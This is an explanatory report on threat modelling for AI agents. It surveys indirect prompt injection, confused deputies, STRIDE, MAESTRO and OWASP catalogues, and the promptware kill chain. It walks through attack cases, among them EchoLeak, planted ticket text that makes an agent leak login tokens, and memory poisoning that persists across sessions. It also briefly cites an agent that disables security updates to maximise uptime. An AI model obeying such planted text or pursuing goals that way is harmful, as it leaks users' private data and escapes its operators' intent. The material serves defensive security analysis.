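# Threat modelling for AI agents: how untrusted content, chained tool calls and combined capabilities lead to harm

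## Agents, untrusted content and threat models

Threat modelling means working out in advance how someone could make a system do harm, and deciding what to do about it. Security engineers developed it for ordinary software and now apply it to AI agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and calling tools to carry out a task. It may search the web, edit files or send email, usually with the permissions of the person who started it. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI developers), gives much the same working description of an agent but notes that the term has no settled definition.

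Strangers wrote much of what an agent reads during a task, and a language model can mistake a sentence on a web page for an instruction.

### One turn of the agent loop

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a convenient example because its source code is public and one of its engineers describes the loop in detail in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026). In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. Codex sends the model a prompt made up of several items: a system message, definitions of the available tools, general instructions, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the user's standing instructions if there are any, the current working directory and finally the request. Each item has a role, and the declared order of priority, from highest to lowest, is system, developer, user, assistant.

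Together these items form the context, which is all the text and images the model has when it decides what to do next. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a function. Here it requests a shell command that prints the README. The model cannot run anything itself, so the program around it, called the harness, executes the command on the user's machine. The harness then adds the output to the context and sends all of it back to the model. The README's text is now part of the context, and the model chooses again. A turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, and it ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool.

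The step that matters most for security is appending a tool's output to the list. Once the output is in the list, it can influence every later choice the model makes, in that turn and the following ones, because Codex sends the conversation history with each new message. When the list grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter one that represents what has happened so far, so a passage may still affect the model's choices after its exact words are gone.

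*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts these inputs by how far they deserve trust. It treats prompts from the developer and the user as trusted, and tool results as untrusted because the agent does not fully control the environment they come from. Document databases and training data fall in between, since most researchers trust them but some attacks start there. Untrusted content is therefore anything in the context that someone other than the user or the operator (whoever set the agent up) could have written or altered, so a README from a stranger's repository is untrusted even if its contents are harmless.

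### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, which programmers can now mostly prevent. An attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by guaranteeing that the database engine never interprets the form's contents as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models offer nothing equivalent. A database engine handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model processes everything as one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, and predicts the next one. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

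The context does carry role labels, and developers train models to rank system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, measured how much these labels affect which instructions models follow. They used 1,080 scenarios, each containing instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as five ways of capitalising the same field name. They then moved identical wording between positions and roles on 14 models with publicly downloadable weights. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, this fell to 23 to 63%. In most conflicts between an operator's policy placed first, in the system message, and later instructions, every Qwen model followed the later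 instructions, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the policy when they acted. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, every model followed text in the real system role (or the developer role, on gpt-oss) less often than the same text sent first as a labelled user message. By the study's keyword count, fewer than 3% of the replies that chose between two instructions flagged or hedged the conflict.

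Those trials involved no attacks, and the largest model had 122 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems. The trials do show that a role label is one of several influences on a model, and that the position of text sometimes outweighs it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models identify the speaker more by how a text sounds than by its role label. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that delimiters, role labels and warnings are useful engineering but do not create a hard security boundary.

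Resistance to prompt injection has improved a good deal. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios the company tested. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Whether 2% is low enough depends on what the agent can do when an attack succeeds and how many tries the attacker has. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) writes that catching 95% of attacks, as some products advertise, is a failing grade in web security. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around defences built into the model. This conjecture is unproven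 and is based on the record so far, first with image classifiers and then with language models.

Telling the agent to ignore everything it reads would not help much either, because some tasks require it to act on what it finds. It may need to follow a project's configuration file, for example, or choose between two actions depending on whether a document contains a certain entry. Wang and colleagues found that many defences score well in existing tests by suppressing such input, but fail on tasks where the agent needs it.

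### Jailbreaks, injections and the confused deputy

Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, complains that many people now take it to mean tricking a chatbot into saying something embarrassing. That is jailbreaking. The person typing is the attacker, and the target is the set of rules that the model's maker has imposed. In indirect prompt injection the person typing is the victim, and the instructions arrive hidden in content that the agent retrieves. (Usage varies. The Frontier Model Forum speaks of "direct" prompt injection when users themselves enter the malicious text, which overlaps with what Willison calls a jailbreak.)

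*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect injection. Until then, researchers had assumed that whoever wrote the malicious prompt was also using the system. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker with no direct access to the victim's application could instead place instructions where the application was likely to pick them up. The attack worked against Bing's GPT-4 chat and against code-completion engines. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where one candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the system to approve the application. The Forum gives an example involving an agent, in which an email from an unknown sender carries hidden instructions, and the recipient's email agent gathers sensitive messages from the inbox and forwards them to the attacker. Security engineers call this last step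 exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it.

That email agent stays within its permissions, which let it read the inbox and send mail. It is a confused deputy, a program that someone induces to misuse its legitimate authority. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the administrators gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the compiler overwrite it.

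Hardy asks what had gone wrong, given that the code was correct when its authors wrote it. The answer is that it became wrong later, on the day someone added the permission to write in that directory. The compiler now drew authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and had no means of stating which one it was using for a given file. Hardy's remedy was to hand the program a separate token for each file, which both identified the file and authorised writing to it. He called these tokens capabilities. (The word has a broader meaning in what follows: anything an agent is able to do or reach, through a tool, a permission or a data source.)

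David C applies the comparison to language models. Designers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, as Hardy did, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and says designers should limit how likely it is to be confused and how much damage that can cause. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C adds, it may be a poor use for a language model.

### MCP servers and skills

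Users and operators rarely build an agent's tools themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools, such as those for checking the weather or reading a company's code repositories. Bolin notes that a server can change its list of tools mid-conversation, and that the sandbox that confines Codex's shell commands does not cover MCP tools. Willison worries that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources, so that only the user ever sees the whole combination.

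A skill is an installable package of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent loads when it needs them. The agent is meant to follow a skill's text, whereas it should treat a web page only as information. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that agents must follow instructions from skills and MCP descriptions to be useful at all, yet can hardly assess where a given instruction came from.

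### What a threat model contains

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy. It organises the work around four questions, which Shostack (2024) explains one by one in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*. The email agent can illustrate them.

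*What are we working on?* People often say "building" instead of "working on", but Shostack avoids the word because it suggests that the team must analyse the entire system, including the finished parts. For the email agent, a short answer might be a model, a tool that reads the inbox, a tool that sends messages and the account both tools use. Many teams draw this as a data-flow diagram.

The question *"What can go wrong?"* is deliberately loose so that people who don't know security jargon can contribute, though mnemonics such as STRIDE can help them remember types of threats. For the email agent, one answer is that it could forward the inbox.

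*What are we going to do about it?* A team can reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. In the email case, the Frontier Model Forum suggests processing mail only from trusted senders, narrowing the agent's access to the inbox, or letting the agent send messages only to approved recipients. Each of these restrictions makes the agent less useful.

*Did we do a good job?* The Manifesto's wording is "good enough", which Shostack considers helpful for beginners but a distraction from the longer view. The question is harder to answer for agents than it usually is for a web form, because the same input can lead to different behaviour on different runs, so one clean test proves little.

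Three further terms recur in threat models. An asset is whatever the defender wants to protect, such as private messages, passwords or the integrity of a code base. An attacker capability is something the analyst assumes the attacker can do. A trust boundary is a point in a system where data or control passes between parties trusted to different degrees. The threat model in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes sensitive files among the assets. It assumes an attacker who controls or influences the web pages, documents, repository content or tool outputs that the agent encounters, but has no access to the model's internals.

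The trust boundary is harder to draw in an agent than in a web application, where the designer can check input at the form. By the time an agent's model chooses an action, trusted and untrusted text have already merged in its context. The paper therefore treats the model as an untrusted component and places the boundary at the interfaces through which the agent reaches files, commands, the network and stored state. A program outside the model permits or rejects each action according to a policy. The main advantage of this arrangement is that it does not depend on the model resisting malicious instructions. It does depend on the policy being right, and the paper acknowledges that checking whether a policy captures what the user meant is an open research problem.

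### Weaponised context and the central question

"Weaponised context" has no settled technical definition. Here it means untrusted content that someone has planted to make an agent that reads it take a harmful action, such as the doctored CV or the stranger's email. Most untrusted content was not planted for that purpose.

How much harm such text can do depends largely on the agent that reads it. The Frontier Model Forum observes that an injection with limited effect on a tightly sandboxed agent could lead to exfiltration from an agent with broad access to files and stored credentials. Examining each tool separately is not enough to assess this risk. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks in which authorised actions cause harm only in combination. A documented flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, followed this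 pattern. Text hidden in a code file induced the agent to read secret keys and then send them out through a command for testing network connections. Reading project files and testing connections are both ordinary parts of a coding agent's work. The product required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it let this one run without approval.

Shostack warns that the more of a system analysts consider at once when looking for these compositional threats, the smaller the share of their findings that anyone can act on. That is a fair objection to studying everything at once. But connecting a third tool to an agent creates a new combination whether or not anyone examines it, and Willison's "lethal trifecta" is one attempt to identify which combinations matter. To produce findings that people can act on, analysts need to answer the narrower question of which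 sets of individually acceptable capabilities let planted text lead to a harmful action.

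## What component diagrams and threat catalogues show and miss

Security teams usually answer "What are we working on?" with a data-flow diagram. Rectangles stand for external entities, which are people or systems outside the team's control, such as a user or a stranger who sends an email. Circles are processes, or running programs. Pairs of parallel lines are data stores, such as a mailbox or a database. Dashed lines mark trust boundaries. Arrows show data flowing between the entities, processes and data stores, and those that cross a trust boundary deserve a closer look.

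To work out what can go wrong, many teams then apply STRIDE, a list of six types of threat that Microsoft developed:

- Spoofing: pretending to be another person or program.
- Tampering: changing data or code without permission.
- Repudiation: denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise.
- Information disclosure: showing data to someone who should not see it.
- Denial of service: making a system too slow or too busy to use.
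- Elevation of privilege: gaining permissions that one should not have.

In the common element-by-element version of STRIDE, the analyst goes through each part of the diagram and considers the threats that apply to it. All six apply to a process. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data flows and data stores, as does repudiation if a store holds logs. Only spoofing and repudiation apply to an external entity. The work is finite, colleagues can divide it among themselves, and a beginner can do it. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, a post for the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, considers STRIDE a good starting point for agents, but notes that it does not cover poisoned training data and handles poorly systems that act on their own or interact with other agents.

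### An assistant that passes every check

*Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) walks through such a review of a company assistant that reads mail, retrieves documents and calls tools. Schneider, a security architect, divides the assistant into four components, and all four pass. Mail comes in through an authenticated connection with limited scope, and standard controls partly check who sent it. The retrieval component parses and filters documents. Access controls protect the language model and its system prompt, and users cannot give themselves new privileges through the model. The tool connectors have an allowlist and permission checks, and no single connector offers a way to gain privileges.

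An assistant like this can still leak a mailbox. In June 2025 researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, called EchoLeak, that started with one email containing invisible text, which nobody had to open. When the user later asked for a summary of recent mail, Copilot retrieved the message and followed the hidden instructions, and its reply made the user's browser send private data to an outside address. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and Microsoft has since fixed it on its own servers. In *Every Component Passed Review*, a talk at the TROOPERS 2026 security conference, Schneider describes the system as moving through legitimate states until it leaked the data.

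The walk-through somewhat understates what STRIDE can catch. Its four components leave out the user's browser, through which the data left, and an analyst who had drawn an arrow to the browser might well have labelled it "information disclosure". Schneider does not blame STRIDE's six categories themselves. An EchoLeak-style attack looks compliant when an analyst applies STRIDE to each component separately, but not when they apply it to the whole path from the email to the browser. However, the analyst must already know that path, because the diagram does not show it.

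### What the arrows leave out

On a diagram of an ordinary program, an arrow from one component to another shows a data flow that the programmer decided in advance. On a diagram of an agent, most arrows run between the model and its tools, and each means only that the model could call that tool. Which tools it does call depends on the task and on what it has read so far. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with its counterparts in four other countries, warns that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated, so that a minor error grows into a major security problem.

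A data-flow diagram has no time axis either. It looks the same whether the agent reads a stranger's web page before it opens a private file or after it has finished all its work, although in the second case the page has much less left to influence. Order matters for permissions too. The joint guidance points out that some systems check an agent's permissions once, at start-up, and go on relying on that decision when circumstances have changed. OWASP's *Agentic AI - Threats and Mitigations* (2025) adds that restrictions on individual tools may not be enough, because an agent can fetch sensitive data with one tool and then include it in a response that other people see. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit body that publishes free security guidance.)

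Stored state lets an attack extend over days. Schneider gives the example of a summary that an assistant writes for one user on Tuesday and that enters another user's context on Friday. The diagram shows a data store with an arrow in and an arrow out, and a reviewer would check it for tampering. But the assistant had permission to write the summary, so the reviewer would find nothing wrong, and the diagram doesn't connect Tuesday's write to Friday's read.

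Finally, two services that never call each other, and so have no arrow between them, can exchange instructions through an agent that uses both. An agent's diagram is roughly a star with the model in the middle, so there is a route from every input to every output. Drawing all these indirect routes as arrows would connect every tool to every other, and the possible combinations would soon be too many to examine by eye. The diagram would be accurate but wouldn't help the analyst choose where to look.

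### An old flaw behind a new agent

A case from 2026 shows how much the connection between a model and a database can matter. *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, from the security company Trend Micro's AI business, TrendAI, describes a flaw in an MCP server that connects language models to PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The server was supposed to let models read the database but never change it. The flaw let certain queries get round that restriction, even though the database itself was working as documented.

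The connector had been obsolete since July 2025, and the monitoring company Datadog publicly disclosed the flaw that August. A packaged copy with more than 100,000 downloads still remained on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software, until early 2026. TrendAI reported it to Docker on 28 January. Docker confirmed the finding two days later and then removed the package.

TrendAI built a simulated customer-support service around the connector. An agent read customers' tickets and posted replies that the customers could see. The agent's database account could also read a table of login tokens and keys that was hidden from customers. Text planted in a ticket led the agent to read those secrets and, through the flaw, write them where the attacker could see them, which took two tool calls.

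TrendAI argues that neither half would have been enough alone. A traditional application sends queries that its programmers wrote, and no employee would accidentally type the unusual kind of query that triggers the flaw. An agent writes its own queries, based partly on what strangers have written. The contrast with a time before AI is somewhat artificial, since the connector was meant to serve language models. Outsiders could reach the flaw because the model behind the connector was given a queue of tickets that anyone could add to.

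A diagram would probably have labelled the arrow between the agent and the database "read-only", which records what the designers intended. A reviewer who trusted that label would have missed the tampering risk, which they could have found by checking the connector's version against published flaws. Routine maintenance would therefore have broken this particular chain. The agent could still have read both strangers' tickets and everyone's login tokens, because that risk comes from combining the two kinds of access, not from an outdated package. TrendAI ran the demonstration in a deployment it set up itself, so the result shows that such a chain can work but not how many real services have one.

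### MAESTRO and its seven layers

Several newer frameworks are meant to fill these gaps. One of them, Huang's MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome), divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers and lists threats for each.

| Layer | What it covers | One of the listed threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The underlying AI model | A hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour |
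| 2. Data operations | Databases and document retrieval | Malicious data in the retrieval process |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | Malicious code in a software library |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers and containers that agents run on | A compromised container image |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing and monitoring | Sensitive data leaking through logs |
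| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across all the other layers | Attackers evading AI-based security tools |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The applications and marketplaces where agents meet users | Someone manipulating an agent into misusing its tools |

The method has six steps. The team sorts its system into the layers, goes through the threats for each layer, looks for threats that cross layers, rates likelihood and impact, plans countermeasures, and then implements them and keeps monitoring. The cross-layer step is the main addition to a component-by-component review. In Huang's example, an attacker exploits a weakness in the container infrastructure (layer 4) to reach a running agent and uses that access to put malicious data in its data store (layer 2). The next update trains the model on that data, which compromises the model (layer 1).

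That is a real chain, and a list of threats per layer would not contain it. But the instructions for the cross-layer step are only to analyse how the layers interact and consider how a weakness in one could affect others, with no procedure for generating candidate chains. Layers are also a coarse unit. The tool that reads a user's inbox and the tool that sends mail may well belong to the same layer, in which case a search between layers would miss the combination that matters most.

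MAESTRO covers much that a diagram of one agent omits, including training data, monitoring systems and the marketplaces where people find agents. But the *00 - Overview* of an online playbook based on MAESTRO and OWASP's guidance advises that a single call to a language model, with no tools, memory or autonomy, probably does not need MAESTRO.

### OWASP's threat list

OWASP deliberately chose not to follow a methodology in its own document, on the grounds that methodologies can put off newcomers. It offers a numbered list of 17 threats instead, along with six plain questions for deciding which of them are relevant:

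- Does the agent work out for itself which steps to take?
- Does it rely on stored memory?
- Does it act through tools, system commands or connections to other systems?
- Does the system authenticate users, tools or services?
- Does it need people to take part?
- Does it consist of several interacting agents?

A "yes" to the question about memory, for example, selects memory poisoning and cascading hallucinations, in which a false statement spreads as the agent stores and reuses it. The question about tools leads to tool misuse, which OWASP defines as manipulating an agent into abusing its tools while it stays within its permissions. OWASP explicitly mentions chaining in this entry and says misuse is hard to detect because an agent can carry out long sequences of actions that each seem legitimate. In one scenario, a customer-service agent extracts customer records and then emails them out.

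OWASP also works through three example systems. One is a company co-pilot with access to the user's mail, files and calendar, much like Schneider's assistant, and 11 of the 17 threats apply to it. Under tool misuse, planted text causes the co-pilot to search the user's data for sensitive information and send it to an outsider in a calendar invitation. People don't usually think of a calendar as a way to send data out of a company, so for a team with a calendar in its diagram, this example is probably more useful than the definition above it.

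Several other OWASP publications build on the list. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies it to systems where several agents coordinate. The playbook mentioned above draws on that guide. It describes problems such as the difficulty of tracing which agent contributed which step to a decision, and the growing number of passwords and keys when every agent has its own. Its *10 - Case Studies* states that the guide's cases are plausible scenarios based on common designs, not actual incidents.

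OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, published in December 2025, is a shorter list that more than 100 experts helped to write. It starts with agent goal hijack and tool misuse. OWASP also has a separate top ten for language-model applications in general. "Excessive agency" rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of that list, according to *The hardest AI security problems...* (Constantin, 2026). This means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires.

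The newest of these guides, OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, came out on 10 November 2026. It is for people who build and defend agents, and its subjects include system architecture, access controls, runtime protection, the supply chain and testing.

### Following one attack through five zones

Schneider's alternative is to begin with a story about an attack and follow it through the system. For this purpose Schneider divides an agent into five zones and assigns a level of trust to each:

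- Input surfaces are all the channels through which data enters the context, including emails, retrieved documents and the descriptions of MCP tools. The agent should trust none of them.
- Planning and reasoning is where the model interprets its goal and selects tools. Instructions that it finds in the context deserve no trust, because they share one channel with data.
- Tool execution covers database queries, file operations and other calls. Trust extends only as far as the current task requires.
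- Memory and state includes the conversation and anything the agent keeps for later. Its trustworthiness is uncertain, since earlier sessions or other users may have written it.
- Communication between agents is only as trustworthy as the worst input that the other agent has received.

Each hand-off between zones is a trust boundary. Schneider regards a data-flow diagram that shows none of these boundaries as only a component diagram.

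One of the talk's examples is a customer-service system with four agents. A triage agent talks to customers, a knowledge agent looks things up, a transaction agent can change accounts and move money, and a supervisor approves and records what the others do. The triage agent is the most exposed to strangers, and it can send ordinary messages to the transaction agent, which has the most power. A customer's ticket contains hidden instructions, the triage agent passes them on, and the transaction agent changes an account. The supervisor logs the change as legitimate because every agent followed the messaging rules. A reviewer who examined each agent separately would have found nothing unusual.

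The written version of the method has eight steps. Schneider first maps the system to the zones, lists the points in each zone where an attacker could introduce content, and traces a concrete scenario from each point through the rest of the system. The riskiest scenarios then become attack trees, with the attacker's goal at the top and the conditions for reaching it below. The attacker must meet every condition joined by "and", but only one of those joined by "or". The tree makes it easier to find a control that blocks several routes at once.

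The analyst next labels the parts of the tree with risks from OWASP's agentic top ten and uses the labels to look up countermeasures. For audits, the analyst can also use the labels to find requirements in AIUC-1, a security standard for AI agents with compliance certified by outside auditors. OWASP published a table linking the two in May 2026, but warned that it "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". OWASP also found eight gaps in the standard, so some parts of a tree had no matching requirement, and the tree itself was the only justification for a control there. In the second-to-last step, the analyst imagines each control failing. In the last, the analyst checks every type of session for Willison's lethal trifecta and the whole analysis against MAESTRO's layers.

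This method comes closest to the problem because it produces paths through the system. Its weakness is that it includes only the paths somebody thinks of, and nobody can tell from the finished trees whether any are missing. Schneider developed the method while reviewing companies' systems and reports that component-by-component reviews of those systems keep giving incomplete results. That is useful professional experience, but it does not measure how many paths the new method finds or misses.

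### The governments' five categories

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the guidance on 1 May. It wrote the guidance with the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance sorts the risks of agents into five categories, each with at least one scenario.

Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which a company gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker who compromises a minor tool that the agent uses can then alter contracts and approve payments. They call this a confused deputy, and add that the logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

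Design and configuration risks include unvetted components and permission checks that happen only once. The agencies' behaviour risks cover both agents that attackers manipulate and agents that pursue a goal in unintended ways. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world, which can let one fault spread. Accountability risks arise because it is hard to establish afterwards which agent or design decision caused an outcome.

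A single chain can involve several of these categories. The procurement case begins with excessive privileges and a compromised component, and it ends with misleading logs. The categories are therefore more useful for assigning responsibility within an organisation than for finding chains, and the agencies do not present them as a complete method. They recommend realistic threat modelling with up-to-date catalogues such as OWASP's and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Their most restrictive advice, which does not depend on any analysis, is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access.

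### Names without paths

The main objection to all these catalogues is that they list chained misuse as a threat but don't show which chains exist in a given system. For example, the answer to OWASP's question about tools is "yes" both for an agent that can read mail and look up the weather and for one that can read mail and send it to anyone. Tool misuse then goes on the list for both, although planted text could do far more harm through the second. The catalogue correctly identifies a type of threat, but the team still doesn't know whether its own set of tools contains a dangerous path. Schneider similarly calls OWASP's top ten a checklist with no map when it is used without the zones.

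Catalogues are quick to use. A team can answer six questions in an afternoon, before anyone has written any code, or for a purchased product whose source code it will never see. Methods that compute chains need much more information, such as the exact inputs and outputs of each tool. Even a complete computation is of little use to people who do not know that a calendar invitation can carry data out of the company, and catalogues are a good way to spread such knowledge. However, they are a weak basis for declaring a system safe, because an analyst can tick every entry without tracing a single path through the system.

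It is hard to say which framework does best, because none of these publications applies several frameworks to the same system and counts the threats each finds. Huang compares six older methods by their strengths and gaps, and Schneider compares the newer ones by purpose.

Even a count of threats might mislead, because the catalogue entries overlap. In OWASP's co-pilot example, an agent that reads planted text and then sends out private data illustrates memory poisoning, tool misuse, goal manipulation and deceptive behaviour. An analyst using a framework with finer labels would count more "threats" in that system without finding any more ways to attack it. A more informative test would be to give several teams a system with known dangerous paths and record which paths each method helped them find.

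## From planted text to harmful action: entry points and stages

To find dangerous paths through an agent, an analyst can start by listing the places where someone else's text can enter its context. For each entry point, it helps to know who can write there and how long the text lasts.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | How long the text lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Its owner, and often anyone who can post a comment | Until someone edits or removes it |
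| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Until someone deletes it; a search can bring up an old message |
| Calendar entry | Anyone whose invitations the calendar accepts | Until someone deletes it, though agents mostly look at upcoming events |
| Shared document | Anyone who can edit it, or share a new one with the user | Until someone edits or deletes it |
| Group chat | Any member | As long as the service keeps the history |
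| Repository issue | On a public repository, usually anyone with an account | Often indefinitely, since closing an issue does not delete it |
| Tool description | Whoever runs the server that offers the tool | As long as the agent uses that server |
| Tool result | Whoever runs the tool or wrote the data it returns | Usually the rest of the conversation |
| Stored memory | The agent, often because of something it read | Across conversations, until someone deletes it |
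| Message from another agent | That agent, and indirectly anyone whose text it has read | The rest of the conversation, or longer if the recipient stores it |

A setting that the user has never looked at sometimes determines who can write to an entry point. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only once the user has responded by email. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, note that Google warns users who choose the known-senders option that senders may learn they are not in the user's contacts. They suspect this warning puts some users off the option.

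The software around the model can also make a stranger's message look like a user's. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, through seven entry points: three group-chat services, email, local files, code repositories and public tutorial posts. They treat group messages as untrusted even where the software passes them to the model in a role that normally carries instructions. Planted group messages succeeded with all five models they tested.

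A first inventory of entry points will probably be too short. In published attacks, text has also entered through a company's online sales enquiry form, hidden writing in an image, a skill file and the end of a web address. A sales form is easy to overlook because people set it up to collect customers' details, and an agent may have started reading the entries years later.

### Text that waits in memory

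An agent's saved notes let an attacker plant text long before it does any harm, as in Schneider's example of the summary written on Tuesday and read on Friday. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, describes the process formally. Mₜ₋₁ is the state of the agent's memory after session t−1. When the user makes a new request xₜ, the agent first retrieves

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where ρ is whatever retrieval method the memory system uses. Suppose the agent reads a planted document in session 3. The document becomes part of that session's record, and the agent may save something from it in M₃. If ρ returns that note in session 8, the agent may then carry out the attacker's objective, although it has read nothing from a stranger that day.

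An agent can save such a note without anyone asking it to. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists four ways text gets into memory. The agent may save it in response to an explicit request, or because of a system prompt instruction to save useful facts. The software may also summarize a long conversation, or the agent may turn a past experience into a procedure for next time.

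In experiments reported in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), outside content led assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to store invented facts about the user. The assistants could use these facts after the original content was gone, so deleting the malicious document would not have solved the problem. Warnings in the prompt helped inconsistently. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) likewise concludes that existing defences against prompt injection cover memory only partly. One likely reason is that a filter for incoming documents would not normally check the agent's own notes.

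*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources describing 284 distinct attacks and found a recurring gap between inserting text and activating it. This means an agent with memory can turn a short-lived entry point into a long-lived one. A web page that the agent visited once belongs in the threat model for every later session that might retrieve a note about it.

### The promptware kill chain

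In 2011 the defence company Lockheed Martin described network intrusions as a "kill chain", a sequence of stages an attacker goes through. Defenders like the idea because blocking any necessary stage stops the attack. In *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), Brodt, Feldman and colleagues adapted it to "promptware", their name for prompts that behave like malware. They sorted 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 into seven stages. The counts below come from their table of incidents.

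| Stage | What happens | Incidents, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text enters the context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its rules or the product's checks | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model find out what it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text survives to influence later sessions | 17 |
| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
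| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The agent does the harm | 36 |

Privilege escalation here mostly means jailbreaking, since the agent often already has the necessary permissions. The category is rather loose and includes both role-play that gets a model to ignore its rules and GeminiJack, an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise in which the product automatically retrieved a document that a stranger had shared.

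Reconnaissance came first in Lockheed Martin's chain, because intruders studied a network before entering it. In promptware it follows initial access. An assistant that the attacker knows nothing about might read a planted web page, and the attacker can use the planted text to make the model find out which files and tools are available. Only one of the 36 attacks did this. In many of the others, the attacker had chosen the target application and worked out the later steps beforehand.

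Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence. A planted email stays in the mailbox but affects the agent only when a search retrieves it, whereas an entry in ChatGPT's or Gemini's long-term memory becomes part of every new conversation. Command and control requires persistence and an agent that fetches content from the internet. In a 2024 demonstration, a planted memory contained an instruction for ChatGPT to keep checking web pages for new commands. Several other attacks gained remote control by getting the agent to run ordinary malware, but Brodt and colleagues do not count these as command and control because the language model is no longer involved.

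Lateral movement lets one injection affect many victims. Morris II, a worm that researchers built in 2024, made email assistants copy the malicious text into outgoing messages, which reached other people's assistants. At the last stage, the agent's permissions limit the damage. The most common outcome was data exfiltration, but others included unauthorised payments, control of household devices and execution of the attacker's code.

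In the stage-count table by Brodt and colleagues, 22 of the 36 attacks covered at least four stages (the abstract gives "at least twenty-one"), and none covered more than five. No attack from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 after that. Brodt and colleagues take this as a sign that the attacks are maturing, but the evidence for a trend is fairly weak because they had only three cases from 2023 and chose prominent incidents, most of them researchers' demonstrations. Their definition of persistence also adds a stage whenever the planted text sits in a mailbox or shared folder, which is how EchoLeak reaches four.

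An attack with more stages is not necessarily more harmful. One attack on Devin, a coding agent, ran the attacker's code on Devin's machine in only three stages. The stages are more useful for checking where a product has defences than for judging harm. Brodt and colleagues found no defences aimed at reconnaissance, and only three against command and control and three against lateral movement. They concluded that every measure strong enough to count as prevention made the product significantly less useful.

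### Stages in the agent's own loop

Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, in *The Agentic Kill Chain*, a paper for an Italian cybersecurity conference in February 2026, order an attack by the agent's decisions instead of the attacker's progress. They start from the observe, orient, decide and act loop, a model of decision-making from military strategy, and divide an attack into four phases:

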